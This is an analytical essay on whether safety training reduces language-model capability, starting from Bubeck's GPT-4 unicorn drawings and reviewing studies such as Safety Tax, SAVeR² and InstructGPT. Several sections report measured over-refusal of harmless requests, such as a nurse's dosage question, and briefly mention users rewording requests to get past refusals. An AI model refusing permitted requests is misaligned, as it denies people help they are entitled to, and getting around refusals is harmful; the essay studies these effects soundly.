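Bubeck's own views on method support this caution. In the podcast, he compared large language models to waterfalls. Watching a waterfall flow in summer and freeze in winter teaches little about the phases of water, because too many things affect it at once. Bubeck wanted researchers to run small, controlled experiments, as physicists do with pure water. Comparing unicorn drawings from successive releases of GPT-4 is much closer to watching a waterfall than to running such an experiment.

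### Did GPT-4 lose general ability?

OpenAI published a more relevant comparison when it launched GPT-4. It tested the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

These exams cover many subjects, so a large general loss of knowledge or reasoning should have lowered the average, but the average didn't fall. That is good evidence that post-training as a whole did not make GPT-4 much less intelligent. It is stronger evidence than the unicorn drawings because it rests on many questions with known answers, but it comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its training did no harm.

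The result is weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to draw. A multiple-choice question only requires choosing a letter, whereas drawing a unicorn in TikZ requires writing a long program whose parts fit together. A model could lose some of its skill at long, open-ended tasks and still choose the right letters. The average can also rise while scores in some subjects fall. If scores had fallen by 9 points on 3 exams out of 30 and risen by about 1.3 points on the other 27, the average would still have gone up by 0.3 points.

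The comparison also doesn't isolate safety training, because the RLHF model was trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, as well as to be safe. Safety training might have lowered the average by 5 points while the rest of post-training raised it by 5.3, for example by making the model better at sticking to the question. Nothing suggests this happened, but the two averages would be the same if it had.

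OpenAI's comparison could also miss a peak partway through post-training, because it covered only the two ends. According to the summary of Bubeck's talk, the drawings first improved and then declined, so the best version came between the earliest and the last. If an intermediate version would have scored 78% on the exams, GPT-4 could have lost 4 points before its release and still have matched the base model. Testing the strongest claim properly would require exam scores for the versions that Bubeck used.

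Metz reports that, according to Microsoft, the public system is not as powerful as the version the company's researchers tested, which supports some loss of capability. But he gives no measurements, and "powerful" could refer to many things. One commenter in behnamoh's discussion cited, as research, a note on the code-sharing site GitHub that describes the early version as "supposedly" more powerful and attributes this to a high alignment tax. The note's source for the early version is the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

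### What did get worse

OpenAI did find one clear loss after post-training, in calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be correct. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained model was much less so.

Calibration can get worse without any change in accuracy. For example, a base model might give the four options in a question probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If training sharpens these as strongly as the joke probabilities were sharpened in the last section, the top option rises to 99%. The model still picks the same answer and is right about 70% of the time on questions like this one, but its probabilities now suggest near certainty, which makes them a worse guide to when an answer needs checking.

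This loss of calibration may be the origin of another popular belief, that safety work made GPT-4 less accurate. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled that OpenAI's launch documents described such an effect. OpenAI's exam averages show no drop in accuracy, and the commenter may have been thinking of the calibration result. Like the exam averages, that result covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show that safety training caused the loss.

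### Does sorting requests destroy knowledge?

Many people find the unicorn story convincing because they have an explanation for it. A commenter called chaxor gave a typical version in the same discussion. In this explanation, safety training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which puts very different requests, such as those for hate speech and those for dangerous materials, in the same category. The model is then supposed to lose information about how they differ, which harms unrelated abilities.

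Even if all its premises are true, the explanation doesn't show why safety training would make GPT-4 worse at drawing unicorns. A model that refuses hate speech and weapons instructions with the same sentence may not need to distinguish them. But requests for unicorns, sonnets and tax advice are all acceptable, and the model still has to answer each one differently. Sorting requests into acceptable and forbidden would therefore mainly put at risk the distinctions among forbidden ones.

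A model also doesn't have to erase other information to learn a new category. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, and a distinction between two categories can take up very little of that space. Users have repeatedly obtained forbidden information from safety-trained models by rewording their requests, so even that knowledge often survives the training. If learning a category did destroy unrelated knowledge on a large scale, GPT-4's exam average should also have fallen.

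Another commenter compared safety training to forcing a person to adopt inconsistent beliefs, which would impair their thinking in general. This argument doesn't depend on the model losing information, but it also predicts a general decline in reasoning, which OpenAI's exam scores don't show.

A more modest, plausible explanation is that adjusting a model's parameters to change one behaviour can disturb another, because the same parameters take part in many tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes these ripple effects. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the magazine that researchers would like to "surgically modify" a model's guidelines without unwanted effects, but have yet to find the best way to do so. Another researcher, McKeown, suggested that OpenAI might have affected GPT-4's other abilities by prioritizing safety.

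Training can have side effects like this whether or not it is classified as safety training. Training a model to write better poems could also make its TikZ code worse, and adding some TikZ examples to the safety data might prevent the damage. The size of the effect would depend on the data and the method, so controlled studies on other models are more informative than an argument about what counts as safety training.

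### Complaints after the release

The unicorn claim concerns versions of GPT-4 from before its release. In behnamoh's discussion, it was used to explain why the public model had seemingly got worse since March 2023, as most participants complained, with buggier code and shallower answers. These complaints and Bubeck's claim could each be true without the other. OpenAI could have changed the public model for reasons unrelated to safety. Several commenters suspected that it had switched to a smaller or cheaper version, because the answers now came much faster.

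Some commenters thought nothing had changed. One pointed to regression to the mean, since people who happened to get unusually good answers at first would later get more ordinary ones and might conclude that the model had declined. Another commenter repeated a few of his requests from early April and found the new answers slightly worse than the ones he had saved, though not by enough to make him stop using the model. A third pointed out that developers could still run the March version. Outsiders could not run the versions from before the release.

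Formal tests of the public model had problems that also apply to the unicorn drawings. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* examines a widely reported comparison by Zou and colleagues, which tested whether GPT-4's code would run exactly as the model returned it but didn't check whether the code was correct. The newer version added material meant to be helpful, so its programs failed the test. This change in presentation looked like a loss of programming ability.

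The mathematics test had a different flaw. The models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. In most cases, the models guessed after writing out what only looked like a check for divisors. A model that can't recognize primes would score 100% on this test by always guessing "prime" and zero by always guessing "not prime", so a change in its usual guess can look like a collapse in mathematical ability. In the same way, a change in how much detail GPT-4 puts into a drawing by default could look like a loss of understanding.

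In April 2023, adamkdean (2023) started *gpt-unicorn*, a public series for which a program asks GPT-4 to draw a new unicorn every day. The series can't test Bubeck's claim, because it began after GPT-4's release, when the model had already had its safety training. It also uses SVG, a common format for web graphics, instead of TikZ, and it doesn't follow a single model. After 757 unicorns, its creator, posting as imdsm in *GPT Unicorn*, reported having just switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, and described the project as a bit of fun and "not real science".

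Later models seem to draw better unicorns. The aggregator Blockchain News reported in *Unicorn Eval 5.2 Demonstrates Advancements in AI Model Evaluation* (2025) that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that December that progress on the unicorn test was continuing, and referred to a "5.2 unicorn" that Bubeck had shared. If the report is accurate, any damage from safety training didn't stop later models from improving at the task. But those models differ from GPT-4 in far more than their safety training. They may also have seen TikZ unicorns during training. Bubeck could reasonably rule that out in 2022, but it became much more likely once his paper and talk had made the unicorns famous.

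## What safety training costs in measured capability

Outsiders can't compare versions of GPT-4 that differ only in their safety training, but they can make such pairs from open models. They test a model, train it further on safety data alone, and test it again. The safety cost is the resulting drop in score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write it as

safety cost = max(0, score before − score after).

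The measure counts drops in score but ignores gains. A model that falls from 60% to 55% after safety training has a loss of 5 points, and one that rises from 60% to 65% has a loss of zero. The average loss can therefore mislead. If half the models in a group lose 5 points and the other half gain 5, the average loss is 2.5 points even though the average score hasn't changed. Averaging the plain change in score avoids this problem.

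The measured drop in capability also depends on which model is the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the drop from the pre-trained base model, so its result includes the effects of any instruction or preference training between that model and the safety-trained one.

### Refusals and lost ability

A model that refuses a harmless request is less useful but not necessarily less capable. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller and the model declines, it may still be able to give the correct dose. A benchmark would usually mark the refusal as wrong, so excessive caution can look like lost capability.

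Sun and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B safety training. Its average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. (Matching safety scores suggest that both results come from the same version of the model.) When the researchers added training on harmless requests that look dangerous, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The refusal tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

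*The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compares 26 models on questions about different cultures, similarly concludes that post-training blocks access to knowledge rather than erasing it. Post-trained models refused more of the sensitive questions, but on the sensitive questions that models did answer, average accuracy was higher in post-trained models (0.66) than in base models (0.48).

Accuracy on answered questions can't fully show whether safety training reduced capability, though, because it can rise if a model refuses the questions it would most likely get wrong. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 48 right. If post-training makes it refuse 30 of them and it gets 46 of the other 70 right, its accuracy rises to 66% even though it gives two fewer correct answers.

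### Early results

Researchers first measured the loss of capability from general preference training, in which safety is only one of several goals. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers, and also trained models to behave as if they had received it. Small models became much worse at programming, while large ones became slightly better. Models of all sizes did slightly worse on a test of predicting missing words.

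OpenAI found losses in a large model when it used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French to English. People still preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

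The remedy was to keep practising the original task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained the model to predict samples of GPT-3's original training text. In simplified form, the model then maximizes

reward for its answers + γ × log probability of the original text,

where γ sets how strongly the original text counts. A change that earns more reward but makes the model worse at predicting French now has a price. OpenAI wrote that a small fraction of the original data was enough to greatly reduce the losses. This result suggests that much of the loss came from training on a narrow set of tasks, since OpenAI reduced it without giving up RLHF.

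In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests that gave no worked examples, and equally well on tests that included a few.

Worked examples show a model what kind of answer a test requires. If RLHF helps larger models only on tests without them, it has probably made those models better at understanding the request instead of teaching them new facts or skills. Some of the losses in other studies may likewise reflect changes in how a model responds to a test.

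Bai and colleagues also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which became easier to manage in larger models. They trained for both goals, so their capability scores don't show how much harmlessness training alone would have reduced capability. The same problem affects *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post arguing that RLHF makes models both less toxic and better at their tasks.

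Another remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which keeps some of the new behaviour and some of the old ability. Lin and colleagues compared many remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) and found averaging particularly effective. They then improved the trade-off by using different proportions for different layers, and tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. Wang, Yu and colleagues report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that a slight loss remains even with such methods.

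### Safety training after reasoning training

Some of the largest reported costs come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the instruction-trained Qwen-32B to write long chains of reasoning. They trained two copies of s1.1-32B, each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies.

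The copies learned from different kinds of reply. DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues built, pairs each question with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, has long chains of reasoning written by another model. The researchers tested reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. They measured harmfulness by asking 1,000 new questions from the BeaverTails dataset and using a classifier to judge the answers.

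| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Subsequent safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but only halved the harmful answers.

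In the table, the SafeChain version scored 7.1 points lower than s1.1-32B but 15.5 points higher than the original Qwen model. The starting model matters because only the comparison with s1.1-32B measures how much capability safety training removed.

The DirectRefusal result is too large to be chance, but the smaller SafeChain losses are less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is three fewer correct answers. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs.

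DirectRefusal had similar effects on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score fell from 55.6% to 40.4%, and LIMO-32B's fell from 49.5% to 34.9%. Their rates of harmful answers fell to 6.3% and 1.2%, respectively.

SafeChain's effects varied much more. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points of reasoning accuracy with no measurable gain in safety, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

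The harmfulness scores also depend on what counts as harmful. One of the paper's example questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Huang and colleagues count answering it as a violation, although many people would consider it an ordinary question about language. Some of the measured gain in safety may therefore come from refusing such requests.

### Why short refusals can damage reasoning

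Every question in DirectRefusal is harmful, and every reply has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. Because no question needs long reasoning, a model can fit the data either by learning to recognize harmful questions and reason briefly about those alone, or by learning to reason briefly about everything. A model that learns the second rule will stop reasoning too early on a hard mathematics problem.

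The GPQA scores fit this explanation. After DirectRefusal, all three reasoning models scored between 34.9% and 40.4%, no better than Qwen-32B before reasoning training, so they had apparently lost the whole benefit of that training. On MATH-500, s1.1-32B scored well below the original Qwen model, so it either lost some earlier ability too or refused some of the problems. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from bad reasoning, a refusal or a loop.

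Training on short answers might lower accuracy by a similar amount even if the answers have nothing to do with safety. Training s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short answers would test this. If its accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the short answers and not learning to refuse.

Length can't be the only cause, because training on datasets with more reasoning can also greatly reduce capability. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested three datasets on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. R1-ACT, whose replies work through the problem, its harmfulness and a solution, lowered measured capability by 36.7 points, nearly as much as DirectRefusal, which lowered it by 39.3. STAR-1 lowered it by 17.1. Xie and colleagues also cite a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better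 balance between safety and ability.

They propose that training a model on text unlike its own causes the damage. The mathematics of next-token training makes this plausible. If a model gives the next training token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many improbable tokens, so it changes the model more, even where the unfamiliar wording has nothing to do with safety.

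Huang and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for SafeChain's small effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A model from the DeepSeek-R1 family generated the SafeChain replies, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so the style of the replies was probably familiar to it. The model may also have learned less from familiar text, which would explain why it became only slightly safer.

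### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to have the model rewrite the safety data before training on it. They ask it to put each piece of reasoning and each final reply into its own words. A filter restores the original wherever the rewritten text exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions. The model then trains on the result in the usual way.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
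|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on the reasoning tests and 38.3% on the safety tests. The paper reports that rewriting raised reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and 21.2% with R1-ACT, but these figures are percentage points. Accuracy rose to about 2.6 times its level without rewriting for DirectRefusal and doubled for R1-ACT. It was still 9.1 points lower than before safety training with DirectRefusal and 15.5 points lower with R1-ACT. With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

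Further experiments support the explanation based on style. As Xie and colleagues added more of the original safety data, the model's outputs moved further from those of the starting model, and its reasoning got worse. As they raised the share of rewritten data, both changes reversed.

But rewriting changes more than style, especially in DirectRefusal, where the original replies all contain the same reasoning, while the rewritten ones can vary and may be longer. This dataset produced the largest improvement, so variety or length could explain part of it. Replacing each reply with a different one of equal length, written by another model, would help separate these causes.

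The scores also depend on a limit of 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The starting model scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at such length, scored 57.4%. The starting model may often have reached the limit before answering. If so, its score understates its ability, and safety training may have reduced its capability by more or less than the table indicates.

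Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They infer that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If that is right, a developer who trains on 1,000 nearly identical refusals makes many unnecessary changes to the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, finds some evidence that refusal training changes behaviour more readily than knowledge, but warns that this doesn't make safety a simple filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

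### Training for safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², starts with a short warm-up on 100 examples. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning problems together, rather than on safety alone.

For harmful requests, the model earns separate rewards for recognizing the danger in its reasoning, producing no harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe advice. For reasoning problems, it earns them for correct answers and working programs. The researchers call all these rewards verifiable, but a program can check only some of them. GPT-4o assigns the safety rewards, so they depend on its judgement.

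The method also removes the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning. Every training step has a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how each parameter should change. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the one for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, improving safety would make reasoning worse, and the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r.

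If the inner product is zero or positive, it leaves g_s unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with safety gradient g_s = (3, −1) and reasoning gradient g_r = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so the safety update would partly undo the reasoning update. The formula adds (0, 1) to the safety gradient, giving (3, 0). The adjusted update still trains safety through the first parameter but no longer moves the second against the reasoning update.

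Sun and colleagues prove that the correction removes the direct conflict but leaves an error that grows with the square of the step size, so the guarantee works best for small steps. It applies only to abilities that the reasoning problems measure, and even a good sample of problems may miss some abilities.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
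| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4% | 73.8% | 60.8% | 94.3% |

(The paper gives the 14-billion-parameter model a starting safety average of 65.8%, but its eight scores average 60.8%.)

The average changes in capability are small and go in both directions, but scores on individual tests changed more. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Sun and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the capability loss from safety training. Their averages support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's programming results do not.

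The gradient correction may also matter less than training on all the data together. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the correction lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.2. Removing the reasoning problems lowered the same scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points. OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT was similar, since it also kept training the model on tasks it might otherwise get worse at.

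Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1. Its score fell by 4 points, compared with 17 in Xie and colleagues' experiment on s1.1-7B. The starting models and tests differed, so no single figure describes how much a safety dataset lowers capability in every case.

### What happens as preference training gets stronger

Most studies compare a model before and after training, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, measured what happened between and beyond those two points. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations, then on a preference dataset that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. This is general preference training, so its effects may differ from those of safety training.

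The researchers put the preference training into one added layer, which let them adjust its strength without retraining. At each token, the model calculates one set of logits with the new layer and one without it, then combines them:

combined logits = λ × logits with the layer + (1 − λ) × logits without it.

At λ = 0 the preference training has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its normal effect. Values above 1 exaggerate that effect. Suppose the correct token leads a wrong one by 2 logits without preference training and by 1 with it. At λ = 2 the lead is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so the two tokens are equally likely. Doubling the strength of the training can therefore turn a small loss of capability into a serious one.

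| Strength (λ) | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 57.0% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 60.1% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 60.7% | 70.4% | 59.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 54.7% | 69.3% | 60.0% |

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.7 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, while Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.3. At normal strength, which is closest to what a developer would release, the same data and method had lowered Qwen's score by 9.5 points and raised Llama's by 3.6. Qwen started with a much higher score, so it had more to lose, but the experiment doesn't establish whether that explains the difference.

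Qwen's MMLU score fell by only 2.1 points over the same range. MMLU requires choosing an option, whereas GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, so a small increase in errors at each step can add up. If the success rate for each step falls from 96% to 92%, the success rate for a five-step solution falls from 82% to 66%. OpenAI's multiple-choice exams could have missed a similar loss in GPT-4.

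A model may also lose a skill because the training data doesn't include it. Qwen's score on the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.0 out of 10 to 5.6 as λ increased. In one case, it solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user then asked it to list the car colours from last to first, it wrote about popular car colours instead.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the preference data caused the drop in the second-turn score, because the data contain only single questions and answers. When they trained the model a second time on the conversation examples before preference training, its second-turn score at λ = 2 rose to 7.1. The extra conversation training reduced the drop without weakening the preference training.

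### How far this applies to commercial models

Huang and colleagues' most damaging procedure took ten minutes on eight graphics processors and used only harmful questions, a single fixed reasoning passage and no practice at other tasks. It shows how much crude safety training can reduce capability, but few companies would want to release a model that had lost half its mathematics score.

Training settings alone can also do a lot of harm. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, making each training step ten times larger lowered Qwen2.5-7B's conversation score from 8.5 to 4.6, with the same data and method. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for all their safety training, so other settings might have given a better balance between safety and capability. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly concludes that how much capability a model loses depends on how researchers train and test it, and recommends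 measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

Commercial developers have good reason to limit capability loss from safety training, because customers notice when a model gets worse. They can mix safety examples with other training, discard versions that lose too much capability, and repeat the process. DeepSeek's technical report on R1, as Huang and colleagues quote it, describes a final round of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. A released model may therefore have lost little capability because its developer worked hard to preserve it.

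Newer methods also suggest that developers can change a model's behaviour substantially with little loss of ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the base model's training data to improve the model's later behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general capability. *Thomson* (2026) describes realigning two existing models, which raised their scores on the target behaviour by about 75 points and changed their average accuracy on 18 benchmarks by no more than a point. Realignment in that project is not the same as safety training, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points.

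Size may help too, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, but recent evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues' results show no clear trend between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. *The Alignment Veto* finds no significant relationship between a model's size and its additional refusals on sensitive questions, and attributes the differences mainly to how developers trained the models.

Sun and colleagues ran the test closest to commercial scale, training the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 examples. The safety score for its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That drop is much smaller than the losses in *Safety Tax*, but MMLU is the only capability score they report for this model. It doesn't show whether the model became worse at long proofs or programs, where the smaller models sometimes lost more.

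## How the GPT-4 claim could be tested

A test of the GPT-4 claim first has to rule out chance. Suppose every checkpoint of a model draws a good unicorn 60% of the time. If someone makes one drawing with each of two checkpoints, the first will be good and the second bad 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

Ten drawings per checkpoint would still be too few. Even if the model hadn't changed, the second ten would contain at least two fewer good unicorns than the first about a quarter of the time, an apparent fall of 20 percentage points or more.

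A standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of drawings needed. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, each checkpoint must make

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

drawings. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a fall from 60% to 40%, p̄ is 0.5, so

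n = (1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693)² / 0.2² = 1.968² / 0.04 ≈ 97.

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of drawings:

| True fall | Drawings per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 |
| 60% to 40% | 97 |
| 60% to 50% | about 390 |
| 60% to 55% | about 1,530 |

The formula assumes that the researcher chose the two checkpoints before seeing any drawings. Suppose six versions each make ten drawings, and every drawing has a 60% chance of being good. On average, the version with the most good drawings will have 7.9 and the last version will have 6. Comparing the two would therefore show an average decline of 19 percentage points even though the versions are equally good. Bubeck's account, in which the drawings improved to a peak and then got worse, could lead a researcher to make this comparison.

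The drawings must also be independent of each other, which rules out greedy decoding.

### Branching from one checkpoint

Researchers can make checkpoints that differ only in their safety training by training several copies of one starting checkpoint on the same general data, plus 2,000 further examples in which the share of safety data varies. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Branch | General examples | Safety examples | Harmless filler |
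|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Low dose | 10,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Medium dose | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High dose | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

All branches train equally on the general examples, so training for helpfulness or steerability can't explain a difference between them. The filler gives the control as much training as the safety branches, so forgetting caused by extra training can't explain a difference either. If the filler replies are also as short as the safety replies, the control has the same chance to learn to answer briefly, which rules out brevity as an explanation.

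Using several doses reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation between training runs for an effect of the dose. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models, as when jiguack's two runs differed by 6 points in accuracy. Collecting more drawings doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two particular checkpoints. A steady fall from the control to the high dose is less likely to be due to chance, and training each branch several times would show directly how much the runs vary.

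Researchers can also approximate doses between or beyond these by blending the logits of the control and a safety branch. Zhu and colleagues explain why this works for reinforcement learning with a distance penalty β. Blending at strength λ approximates training with a penalty of β/λ, so a λ of 2 acts like halving the penalty. The match is inexact because the blend works token by token, while the penalty applies to whole answers. Researchers also have to blend the logits rather than the models' internal states, because when Zhu and colleagues merged those states in early layers, the output often degenerated into a string of exclamation marks.

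Every branch should draw the same objects from the same prompts, on the researchers' own machines, with the same software, temperature and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). This prevents changes in how a company serves its model from affecting the results. Settings can matter a lot even when the parameters stay the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched on the thinking mode of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 31.7% to 40.8%.

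The raters should see the drawings in random order without knowing which branch made them, so that their expectations can't affect the scores. A checklist of features, such as whether the horn is on the head and the legs join the body, would help to separate style from ability, because a plain drawing with every part in place could score as well as an ornate one. The test should count refusals and programs that don't run separately from bad drawings.

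The test should include other tasks unrelated to safety, such as drawing bicycles, solving algebra problems and translating, to show whether a decline affects only unicorns, only drawing or ability in general. The starting checkpoint must also be reasonably good at the tasks. A small open model that can almost never draw a unicorn can't get measurably worse at it, so the researchers may have to choose simpler objects.

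Outside researchers have already run a similarly controlled comparison for another purpose, described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They put two versions of OLMo 2, an older relative of Olmo 3, through the same post-training, with byte-identical data at every stage and settings that differed only in names, file locations and the starting model. But testing the safety claim would require using the same starting model and varying the data.

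Published checkpoints can't replace such an experiment, because their training differs in too many ways. Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B but couldn't attribute the differences between its Think and Instruct versions to reasoning training, since the data and goals also differed. Later checkpoints also aren't always safer. On AILuminate, a set of hazardous requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 35.4% in the base model to 4.8% after the Instruct version's imitation training, then rose to 9.8% in the finished model. The order of GPT-4's releases is therefore a poor guide to how much safety training each one had.

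### A change in behaviour mistaken for a loss of ability

Even a real fall in scores doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions. The first edition's tests of mathematics and code had the flaws described earlier. A later edition added 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors) to the 500 primes, and checked whether GPT-4's programs worked after the researchers removed any text around the code.

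| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, asked to reason in steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, asked to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, asked only for the answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programs that passed exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed without the extra text | 52% | 70% |

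The June version called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. It had also almost stopped showing its reasoning, although the prompt asked for steps, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers asked for only the answer, the gap between the versions was 8.6 points instead of 32.9, so about three quarters of the decline came from the missing steps.

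The happy number task shows this even more clearly. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. When asked for steps, the June version again left them out and did far worse than the March version, but it did slightly better when both gave only the answer.

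The apparent decline in programming becomes an improvement when the formatting marks around the June version's code are removed. Without them, 35 of the 50 programs passed, compared with 26 in March. A gain of that size on 50 problems could still be due to chance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied to the first edition in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of capability. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers of their own, the March version labelled almost all of them prime, so they concluded that both versions were guessing.

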